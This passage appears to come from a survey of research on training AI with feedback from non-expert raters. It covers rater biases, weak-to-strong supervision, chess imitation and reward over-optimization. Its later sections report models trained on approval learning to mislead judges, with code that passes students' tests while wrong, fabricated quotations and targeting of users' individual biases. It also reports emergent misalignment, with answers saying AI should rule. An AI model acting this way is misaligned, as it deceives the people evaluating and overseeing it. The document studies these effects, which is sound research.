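The votes don't show that this preference is a mistake, since better models may also lay out their answers better. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the site's ranking of models for all these features, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. If voters had been rewarding presentation over substance, the adjusted ranking should have agreed better with tests of the models' abilities. Instead, its correlation with one broad index of ability was 0.635, compared with 0.717 for the original ranking, though only 38 models appeared in both the ranking and the index.

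A reward model can learn from its training data to score polished writing higher. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined an older open reward model and found that it scored eloquent text 0.81 points higher than otherwise similar text. It scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text. Before the model was trained on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, it scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher, so training on those preferences seems to have reduced the effect of eloquence on its scores.

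None of these results measures how often a novice would choose a polished wrong answer over a plain right one. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that separating the effect of presentation from that of quality requires an experiment that changes the presentation but not the content. The evidence for this bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for biases related to length or tone.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

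All these biases affect raters who have a preference, but sometimes raters have none. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for non-attitudes in two datasets of scores from 0 to 100. These were PRISM, which contains the comparison about the South African president, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The researchers used a program to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They counted 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms as inconsistent, meaning that the two scores differed by at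 least 15 points.

Some people even scored the same reply to the same question differently. One person rated a model's ordinary greeting in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases and classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have an opinion about. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps finding it balanced in one case and evasive in the other.

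These labels are the researchers' interpretation, and carelessness could explain some of the scores. The 44 cases contained only inconsistent ratings, so they do not show that more than half of all ratings are non-attitudes.

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13.2 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half, so they skewed the ratings in one direction as well as adding random noise. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

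Ghafouri and colleagues report in their summary that removing the less consistent half of raters shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but in their detailed results 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves. If the halves were equal in size and every rater counted equally, the removal would raise the average by 6.6 points.

The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent but tells the developer nothing. People who use the top of the scale also have less room to vary, which could make strict raters look more consistent than lenient ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters in this way produces a better reward model. But their results show that excluding different raters can change a safety label, and that demographic and psychological traits do little to predict who will be inconsistent.

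### When learners rate their teaching

Students can misjudge how much a lesson taught them. This matters for AI tutors because a company could easily train one on ratings from the students it teaches.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning in response to being actively engaged in the classroom*, randomly assigned physics students at Harvard either to a polished lecture by an experienced instructor or to a class on the same material where they worked on problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The students who worked in groups scored higher on a test straight afterwards but felt that they had learned less. Both differences were roughly half a standard deviation. Struggling with a problem can feel like failing to learn, and a smooth lecture makes the subject seem easier than it is.

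Ratings can also mislead about long-term learning. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exams. Professors with better student ratings tended to have students who did better in that course but worse in later courses that built on it. An AI tutor trained to earn such ratings might learn to prepare students for the next test at the expense of deeper understanding.

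A small experiment suggests that learners may not notice when a chatbot gives them bad help. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two programs. Each program contained four planted mistakes, such as failing to shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets. Every student used one chatbot that supported their misconceptions and another that corrected them.

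With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their false beliefs, relied more on unhelpful advice and did significantly worse on the task. Yet they rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness and reliability, and 71% noticed no difference. Unlike the students in the physics classes, they did not rate the worse teaching higher, but a developer could not have told from their ratings which chatbot was better.

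### Experts can disagree as well

Replacing novices with experts does not guarantee a clear signal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about problems such as depression, addiction and psychosis. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of possible harm. They used detailed written criteria and had first practiced together for 90 minutes.

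Jafari and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the answers. The maximum is 1, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists' agreement ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly the answer explained the AI's limitations) to 0.295 for active listening. It was 0.204 for correctness, which might seem the most factual of the eight criteria.

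The figure for boundaries was low because the psychiatrists applied different standards. One gave a high score only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the answers that the second psychiatrist gave a 4, the first gave 96% a 2. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging a 2 and a 4 gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

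Differences in strictness would matter less in preference comparisons, but the psychiatrists also differed in what they valued. One looked first at whether the answer could cause harm, another at whether it would encourage someone to seek help, and the third at whether it paid attention to the person's culture. They disagreed most about answers that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about answers about ADHD.

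The study included only three psychiatrists, so it cannot show how common each outlook is in the profession. It is also weak evidence about fields where experts can check an answer against an agreed fact. The developer could settle the boundaries question by deciding whether the model should always include a reminder and asking annotators to apply that rule.

### Lack of knowledge or the rating task?

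Knowledge should help most against confident tone and false agreement, because someone who knows the answer can ignore how the model presents it. Most participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study lacked that knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time. Students who rate teaching lack a different kind of knowledge, because they may understand the lesson and still misjudge how much they will remember.

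The preference for length seems to come largely from the task, since even lawyers with years of experience showed it. Comparing two long documents is tiring, and length is an easy substitute for quality. Yang and colleagues also had the lawyers score documents against checklists written by other legal experts. Scoring took a median of 4.7 minutes per document, while a direct comparison took 1.9 minutes. The checklist scores put the better document ahead 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. The rating method therefore changed the result even though the raters' knowledge was the same. However, direct comparison is not clearly better, because length accounted for much of its success.

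Non-attitudes also come partly from the task, as when annotators have to score a greeting. Letting them skip items could help, but some will skip to avoid work, just as players of Zhou's image game declared ties to avoid it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing annotators a few items twice, which would at least show how stable their answers are.

Annotators can misunderstand a question and still answer it consistently, so repeating items will not reveal the misunderstanding. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. More specific questions reduce this problem. Coyne points out that asking people whether a statement is true, given what they know, draws on their knowledge, whereas asking whether a system should be able to make that statement invites them to decide policy.

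Users who rate their own conversations may prefer replies that agree with them, both because agreement is flattering and because they may not know enough to see that their opinion is false. A developer could ask outsiders to rate the conversations instead. Outsiders have less reason to enjoy the flattery, but they may hold the same opinion or share the same misconception.

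## Does a model trained on novice labels copy the novices' mistakes?

Imitation learning trains a model to make the novices' labels or actions as probable as possible. A perfect imitator would repeat each mistake as often as the novices make it. Real models often do better. In Yoo and colleagues' simulation, for example, models coped well with random labeling errors. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous, because a model can learn the pattern.

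### A chess program that outplayed its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models to play chess by imitating weak players. They filtered about a billion games from the website Lichess, keeping only those by players below a certain rating. New Lichess players start at 1500, so a rating of 1000 is low. The training data included the written moves and the result of each game, but not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. A model lost the game if it failed five times to produce a legal move.

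Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a conventional chess program, set to three levels. The models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 when they almost always chose their most probable move. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

A setting called temperature controls how a model chooses its moves. At temperature 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts a person would. At a lower temperature *T*, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which favors the likelier moves. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move.

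Two invented positions show how this affects mistakes. In both, 40% of players find the best move. The other 60% split evenly among three weaker moves in one position, and all fall into the same trap in the other. The table shows how often a perfect imitator would play the best move.

| Temperature | Mistakes split among three moves | Everyone makes the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
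| 0.5 | 57% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 16% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

Choosing the most probable move therefore works like a vote among the players. The best move wins if it is more popular than any other single move, even without the majority that the jury theorem requires. Few players reach exactly the same position after the opening, so the model has to combine choices from similar positions. This benefit disappears at temperature 1, where Zhang and colleagues prove that an ideal imitator cannot beat the best player in its data, because its expected result is the average of all the players' results.

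They also show that the players need not all be good at the same things. Suppose one student knows fractions and guesses at geometry, while another knows geometry and guesses at fractions. On every question, one student gives the correct answer and the other sometimes guesses it, so the correct answer is the most probable one in their combined data. A model that learned from both and gave the most probable answer would do better than either student. Even one person's data can be enough to train a model that outperforms them, if their mistakes are random.

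In the chess games, the improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised its estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the way weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

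Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because its players' mistakes were too similar. In common positions, moves varied less in the dataset of players rated up to 1500 than in the two datasets with lower rating limits. Random slips may explain the difference between how 1000 and 1500 players play, but they do not explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players.

This explanation rests on only three datasets, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that many games share, mainly openings and endgames. None of the models clearly exceeded a rating of 1500. This limit may have come partly from the models, which were small and had to track the board without being shown it.

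### Chess programs built to repeat human mistakes

Other researchers have wanted a program to make the same mistakes as people. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of nine chess programs. Each learned from players in a different narrow rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The researchers judged each program by how often it predicted the move a person made, including blunders. The programs predicted the person's move about half the time, and each was best at predicting players near the level it had learned from.

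The Maia programs nevertheless play better than the people they learned from. According to the project's documentation, this is because they make the average move of players at the level they were trained on. A program that always picks the most likely move avoids mistakes that only a few players make, but repeats those that are more common than the right move. Maia's remaining blunders therefore roughly show which mistakes players at each level share.

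The same should apply to novice labels. A classifier normally outputs its most probable label, so it can avoid copying novices' occasional slips but will repeat a shared misconception every time. A chatbot trained on novices' written answers usually runs at a higher temperature, so it may also reproduce some of the slips.

### Weak models that train stronger ones

OpenAI researchers studied a related question by replacing the human supervisors with small models. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know how people could one day supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Their experiments had three steps:

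1. Train a small model on reference labels, then have it label new items. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Train a larger model, called the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on reference labels, to find out how well it could have done.

If the student does better than its supervisor, this is weak-to-strong generalization. The researchers measured it as

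share of the gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (best possible − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the model trained on reference labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2 (a model from 2019), it typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from almost nothing with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. It was usually only about 10% for predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to the preference comparisons that novices are often asked to make.

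The weak labels can work because the larger model, the student, has already learned a great deal from its original training text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. However, given enough data, a student that keeps fitting the labels should end up copying its supervisor exactly. *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, a forum post with the same title as OpenAI's paper, summarizes theoretical work on when the student instead improves on its supervisor, which happens if it cannot reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without making additional errors.

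The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. In many cases, they agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, both must be wrong on at least 15%, which is half of the supervisor's mistakes. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell, even within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on language tasks, but finding that point requires reference labels.

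Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by also training the student toward its own confident answers. In the usual version, the training target is halfway between the weak label and the student's own answer. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 40% chance of being true, and the student leans strongly toward "true". The student's answer counts as 100%, so the target becomes 70% and the student learns "true" even though the weak label favored "false". For the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

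### Equally accurate labels can train very different models

Burns and colleagues then tested whether the kind of mistake mattered. For each dataset, they made several sets of labels with the same error rate. The errors fell on random items in one set, on the longest items in another, and on the items that a well-trained large model found hardest or easiest in others. The students' results varied widely. Students often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. When the errors fell on the longest items, students picked up the mistakes much faster than they did with an ordinary weak supervisor.

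A simpler experiment showed the contrast more clearly by training only a basic classifier, the student, on a model's internal description of each science question. Some weak supervisors used part of the same description, so the student could reproduce their labels perfectly. The student did hardly better than the supervisor when trained on these labels, but much better when the same number of wrong labels were placed at random.

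Yoo and colleagues' simulation, with its randomly placed errors, therefore tested the kind of mistake that students most easily ignore.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a supervisor adds to what the student can already do. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) ask how a student that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% with labels from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time. Their explanation is that the two are right about different things. A learner whose mistakes differ from the model's may therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate learner who makes the same mistakes as the model.

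### Deciding when to trust a weak label

Research in 2025 and 2026 has increasingly focused on choosing which weak labels to use. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a strong model to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. If the predicted chance was high, they used the model's own answer as the label. Otherwise they used the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. In the hardest version of their test, GPT-2 supervised a model with 14 billion parameters:

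| Task | Weak supervisor | Student, all weak labels | Student, selected labels | Student, reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 93.4% |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 64.9% | 65.9% | 68.6% | 89.9% |
| Everyday reasoning about a text | 67.2% | 72.0% | 75.1% | 89.7% |

Selection helped on all three tasks but left a large gap on two of them. Burns and colleagues' method of training toward confident answers scored only 62.2% on the yes-or-no questions, lower than the supervisor. If a student is confident in a wrong answer, training on that answer reinforces the error.

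In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came much closer to the results obtained with reference labels. They trained a small program on one set of questions with known answers to judge whether a weak model's answer was correct, based on the numbers the model computes internally while producing it. They then used the program to score labels on other sets and kept only the highest-scoring labels.

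In one test, the weak model answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. A 13-billion-parameter student from the same family scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on a random sample of weak labels, and 80.9% after training on the trusted ones. Training on reference labels raised its score to 81.2%. Across eight pairs of models on such knowledge questions, the trusted labels did about as well as reference labels in five cases and significantly better in one. The scoring program became less reliable when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

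Throwing out doubtful labels has a drawback, because the doubtful items are often the hard ones. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that only removing wrong labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the student does worse on hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also found that their method favored easier chess puzzles. The easier puzzles helped their smaller students learn but did not account for the larger students' gains.

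A different approach is to repair the training data. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) first trained a model on unreliable demonstrations. They then had unreliable judges compare each demonstration with one written by the model, replaced the original whenever the judges preferred the model's version, and trained again. This improved results in mathematics, programming and safe instruction following. The method relies on the judges recognizing the better answer, so it would probably not correct a mistake the judges share.

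Supervisors are less useful when they label unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained weak supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label 19 kinds of distorted photographs. On 11 of the 19, the student model trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. A language class that has practiced on restaurant reviews might have a similar problem when labeling legal contracts.

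Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each. The student started with the items on which all the supervisors agreed, and usually learned to give the most weight to the most accurate supervisor. Human novices, though, would agree on some items because they share a misconception. The student would then start with the same bias that Dawid and Skene's method has when most of the judges make the same mistake.

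### How well do weak models stand in for people?

The weak-model experiments by Burns and colleagues fit novices better, in one respect, than they fit the future problem of supervising superhuman systems. The researchers worried that their results were too favorable because the student models had already been trained on text by capable people, whereas nobody may have written down what a superhuman system knows. For school subjects, such prior training is normal. A model that learns from beginners in Korean, for example, has usually been trained on a great deal of text by fluent speakers.

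The experiments are probably too optimistic in another respect, because human mistakes may be much easier for a large model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. Models learn from enormous amounts of text by people with ordinary false beliefs, but a large model has little reason to have learned how a particular small model goes wrong. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

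Burns and colleagues tested how much this could matter by making imitation trivial. They added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's opinion and asked what the student thought, so the student could reproduce the weak labels just by reading that sentence. The student recovered only 0.2% of the gap, compared with around 20% in the original tasks. Training toward confident answers recovered about 5%, down from around 80%. This is an extreme case, since real questions seldom state the annotator's opinion so openly, but it shows how much the favorable results depend on the supervisor's mistakes being hard to predict.

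Some newer methods also need information that people cannot supply. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' program, for example, uses a weak model's internal activity. A project could instead try to predict errors from the type of question, the annotator's record or the time taken, but these clues may be much weaker. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

Ye and colleagues ran experiments with people as well as small models. Workers wrote and compared answers under time pressure, and the researchers' method of repairing the data still helped. This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but a knowledgeable person in a hurry makes different mistakes from an unhurried person who has misunderstood the subject. Jeon and colleagues' substitutes for a varied group of annotators were less like real people. They were mostly copies of the same kind of model with different random starting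 values.

### Which errors can a student inherit?

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out mathematically how a supervisor's errors reach the student. Suppose the task is to score essays. If *f* is the score an essay deserves and *e* is the supervisor's error, the supervisor's score is

g = f + e

A student model can learn only the part of its teacher's error that it can represent. Suppose a teacher scores handwritten essays too high when they are long or the handwriting is neat, and a student model is trained on those scores using typed copies of the essays. The model can learn the bias toward long essays because it can measure length from the typed text. The bias toward neat handwriting largely disappears, as long as neatness is unrelated to anything in the text.

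Call the average squared size of the representable part *R* and that of the other part *U*. Let *A* be the error that the student would make even with perfect labels, because it can't capture everything that makes an essay good. In the simplest case that Li and Cai consider,

supervisor's error = R + U

student's error = A + R

The student improves on its supervisor whenever *U* is larger than *A*. In Li and Cai's example, *A* is 2 and the supervisor's error is always 5. The student's error is 3 if *R* is 1 and *U* is 4, but 6 if *R* is 4 and *U* is 1. Two equally accurate groups of annotators can therefore produce models of different quality.

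Comparing the supervisors with one another does not solve the problem. Suppose two teachers share an error *c* and have individual errors *d₁* and *d₂*. The difference between their scores is

(f + c + d₁) − (f + c + d₂) = d₁ − d₂

An error that two teachers share cancels out when their scores are compared. If they give an essay 14 and 16 points, it may deserve 15, with each teacher one point off, or it may just as well deserve 10, with both far too generous. Having the same two teachers score more essays would not settle this, since every set of scores fits many combinations of true scores and shared errors.

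One reliable score of 10 from an expert would reveal that the teachers were 4 and 6 points too high on that essay. Li and Cai call such reference labels anchors. They show that with *m* supervisors and *n* anchors, the expected extra error from choosing the wrong mix of supervisors can be kept below

v² · (m − 1) / n

where *v²* is an upper limit on the average squared size of the anchor labels. With five supervisors and 100 anchors, this is 4% of *v²*. The number of anchors needed depends on how many supervisors there are to choose between, and not on how complex the student model is.

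However, choosing a better mix of the two teachers' scores does not generally remove their shared error *c*, because any weighted average with weights that add up to 1 still contains all of it. Unless the teachers' individual errors happen to offset *c*, someone has to correct the scores. Randomly chosen anchors, like check items, can also miss a rare misconception.

The theory assumes that training a model on an equal mix of two sets of labels gives exactly the average of the two models produced by training on each set separately. This holds for some simple methods, such as fitting a linear formula to fixed features, but not in general for adjusting a whole language model. Li and Cai also measured error only as squared distance and tested their results only on artificial data. Their formulas therefore explain how equally accurate labels can lead to different results, but cannot predict how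 much of a misconception a chatbot would pick up from a class of students.

### Popular falsehoods in the training text

A language model starts imitating non-experts before any annotator labels data for it, because ordinary people wrote much of its original training text. Lin, Hilton and Evans tested the consequences in *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through you, but a model could pick up the joke that they grow in your stomach.

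The best model tested gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models were generally less truthful, although they did better on trivia questions not based on misconceptions. Burns and colleagues later found the opposite with weak supervisors, whose mistakes larger students copied less. This is probably because popular falsehoods, unlike a small model's mistakes, appear repeatedly in the training text, so a better imitator reproduces them more reliably.

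*TruthfulQA* is now mainly of historical interest. The models it tested had not had the training that makes today's chatbots answer helpfully, and its questions and answers have been public for five years, so newer models may have seen them. In early 2025, Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right answer in the original multiple-choice version 79.6% of the time without using the question. The test's creators then released a version with two choices per question. A high score today would not show that a model is free of popular misconceptions, particularly ones the test does not include.

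### When wrong answers change behavior elsewhere

Training a model on bad answers in one subject can affect its behavior in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning that the code was insecure. When asked selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some that said AI should rule over people.

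Other researchers found similar effects without using code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice. The wider misbehavior appeared once the incorrect share reached 25% to 75%, depending on the subject. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed it.

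Unlike honest mistakes, the answers in these experiments were bad by design, so training on them could push a model toward the general behavior of someone who gives harmful advice. To test whether the apparent purpose mattered, Betley and colleagues changed the requests to say that the insecure code was for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the wider misbehavior did not appear.

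Novices who make mistakes are mostly trying to answer correctly, and they usually get many other answers right. A physics student who believes that a thrown ball carries a fading upward force isn't trying to mislead anyone. A model that imitates the student would more plausibly learn the false belief about motion, and perhaps other beliefs common among beginners, than a tendency to cause harm.

That expectation is reasonable, but the experiments do not establish it. A model is trained only on the answers, and confident bad medical advice can look the same whether the writer was malicious or misinformed. The error rates can also be similar. In Pădurean and colleagues' sample, about 23% of the students' explanations of faulty programs were wrong, close to the lowest share at which Wang and colleagues saw wider effects. The models trained on those explanations did well at explaining the same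 programs, but the tests did not cover their behavior in other subjects.

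## What happens when a model is trained to win novices' approval?

A model that imitates novices repeats their rare mistakes only rarely. Reinforcement learning can make rare mistakes common, because it reinforces any answer that scores well, including wrong answers that no novice would have written but most would approve.

### How a rare blind spot becomes a common answer

Suppose a model's answers fall into three groups (all figures invented). Sixty percent are right, and novices approve 80% of those. Another 39% are plainly wrong, and novices approve 20% of those. The last 1% are wrong in a way novices rarely notice, so they approve 95% of those. The developer has the model write many answers, keeps the approved ones, trains the model to imitate them, and repeats. Each round multiplies a group's share by its approval rate and rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

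| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong but convincing | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 56.8% |
| 1 | 84.6% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 96.6% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 91.5% | 0.0% | 8.5% | 81.3% |
| 20 | 65.9% | 0.0% | 34.1% | 85.1% |
| 40 | 5.8% | 0.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

The first few rounds of training help a great deal because they remove the plainly wrong answers. Once those are gone, approval can rise further only if convincing wrong answers replace right ones. This is called over-optimization, which means training on an imperfect measure past the point where true quality starts to fall, even though the measured score keeps rising. Developers usually penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, which has roughly the same effect as stopping training early. But approval rises in every row of the table, so a developer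 who tracks only approval cannot tell when to stop.

The convincing group could win approval through any weakness that many raters share, such as a liking for confident or agreeable answers. How fast the group grows depends on how much more often novices approve its answers than right ones. If novices approved both equally often, the group's share would never reach 2%.

### Students who judged programs under time pressure

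Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to difficult algorithmic problems. The problems had an average of 34 tests each, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed them all.

The judges were ten college students studying computer science or electronic engineering. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, students wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated the students' use of few, simple tests by rewarding the model that wrote the programs whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

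This reward was a good stand-in for the students' verdicts. It correlated with them at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different students' verdicts. The programs' true correctness correlated with the students' verdicts at only 0.49.

The second task was reading comprehension. A model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students recruited online, were given the passage and three minutes to judge. Wen and colleagues trained the model twice, once with a reward model based on judgments of similar arguments and once with one based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots.

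Each group judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but approval rose in all of them:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
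| Reading, public votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |

The last column is the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. In the last row, the judges did worse than chance after the model was trained.

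The students spent slightly longer judging the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but nine of the ten made more mistakes than before.

A project therefore cannot measure its annotators' accuracy once and rely on the figure afterwards. If the students' mistakes were independent, a vote among seven of them would be right 86% of the time at their original error rate, but only 59% of the time at the later one. Even the 59% figure is probably optimistic, because students who all write the same kind of simple test will miss the same faults.

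### What the models learned to do

Before training, an incorrect program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, incorrect programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests but every test the student tried. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the student's first one.

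The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, which split a program into small named parts, and more tangled chains of conditions. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests. The programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that students look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

In the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained one did so more convincingly. To support a wrong answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic statistics, and a judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes gave its mistake away by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end, while the trained model defended the same answer throughout.

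To test whether the reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading task, judges often answered that they were unsure, because the training had not rewarded persuasive arguments. This suggests that the gap between approval and truth, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the damage.

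All the students were experienced in Python, and both groups of judges had passed a trial round that removed careless or gullible candidates, so the judges were not complete novices. True beginners might be easier to mislead, but the experiment did not compare judges of different ability. The models were also small and are now old. Judges might have caught more of the faults if they had been given an hour instead of ten minutes.

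### A dispute over the reading results

A later attempt to build on this work raised serious doubts about half of it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from the truncated text. The reward models received none of the passage, so the reward could depend only on how an argument sounded. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

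Using the reward based on public votes, Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model that could read long texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

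When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell. So the missing text explains why the model learned so little, but the fall in accuracy also depended on other details of the original setup.

Wen's team replied in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said that many companies also shorten texts during training, and that they deliberately hid the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long document. Many novices do lack that time, but this does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that answers, since a real chatbot usually has more information than the novice rating it.

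The critique also has gaps, because Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three rewards and did not repeat the part with human judges. They therefore cannot say whether training made the newer model's remaining wrong answers more convincing to people.

The programming result looks more reliable. The training setup cut off the end of about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. The programming task is also closer to a novice judge's situation, because the model could have found right answers but the reward failed to distinguish them from wrong ones.

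### When the model can tell its judges apart

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. They distinguish annotators, who rate other people's conversations, from users, who rate their own. Micah Carroll, one of Chandna's co-authors, had already studied users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024).

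A model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer, so it can gain only from weaknesses common among annotators, and a bias that affects one person in fifty has little influence. But users reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation. If the model can identify the one user in fifty with such a bias, it can treat them differently without losing approval from anyone else. Training on user feedback can therefore teach a model to exploit mistakes that a majority vote would have removed.

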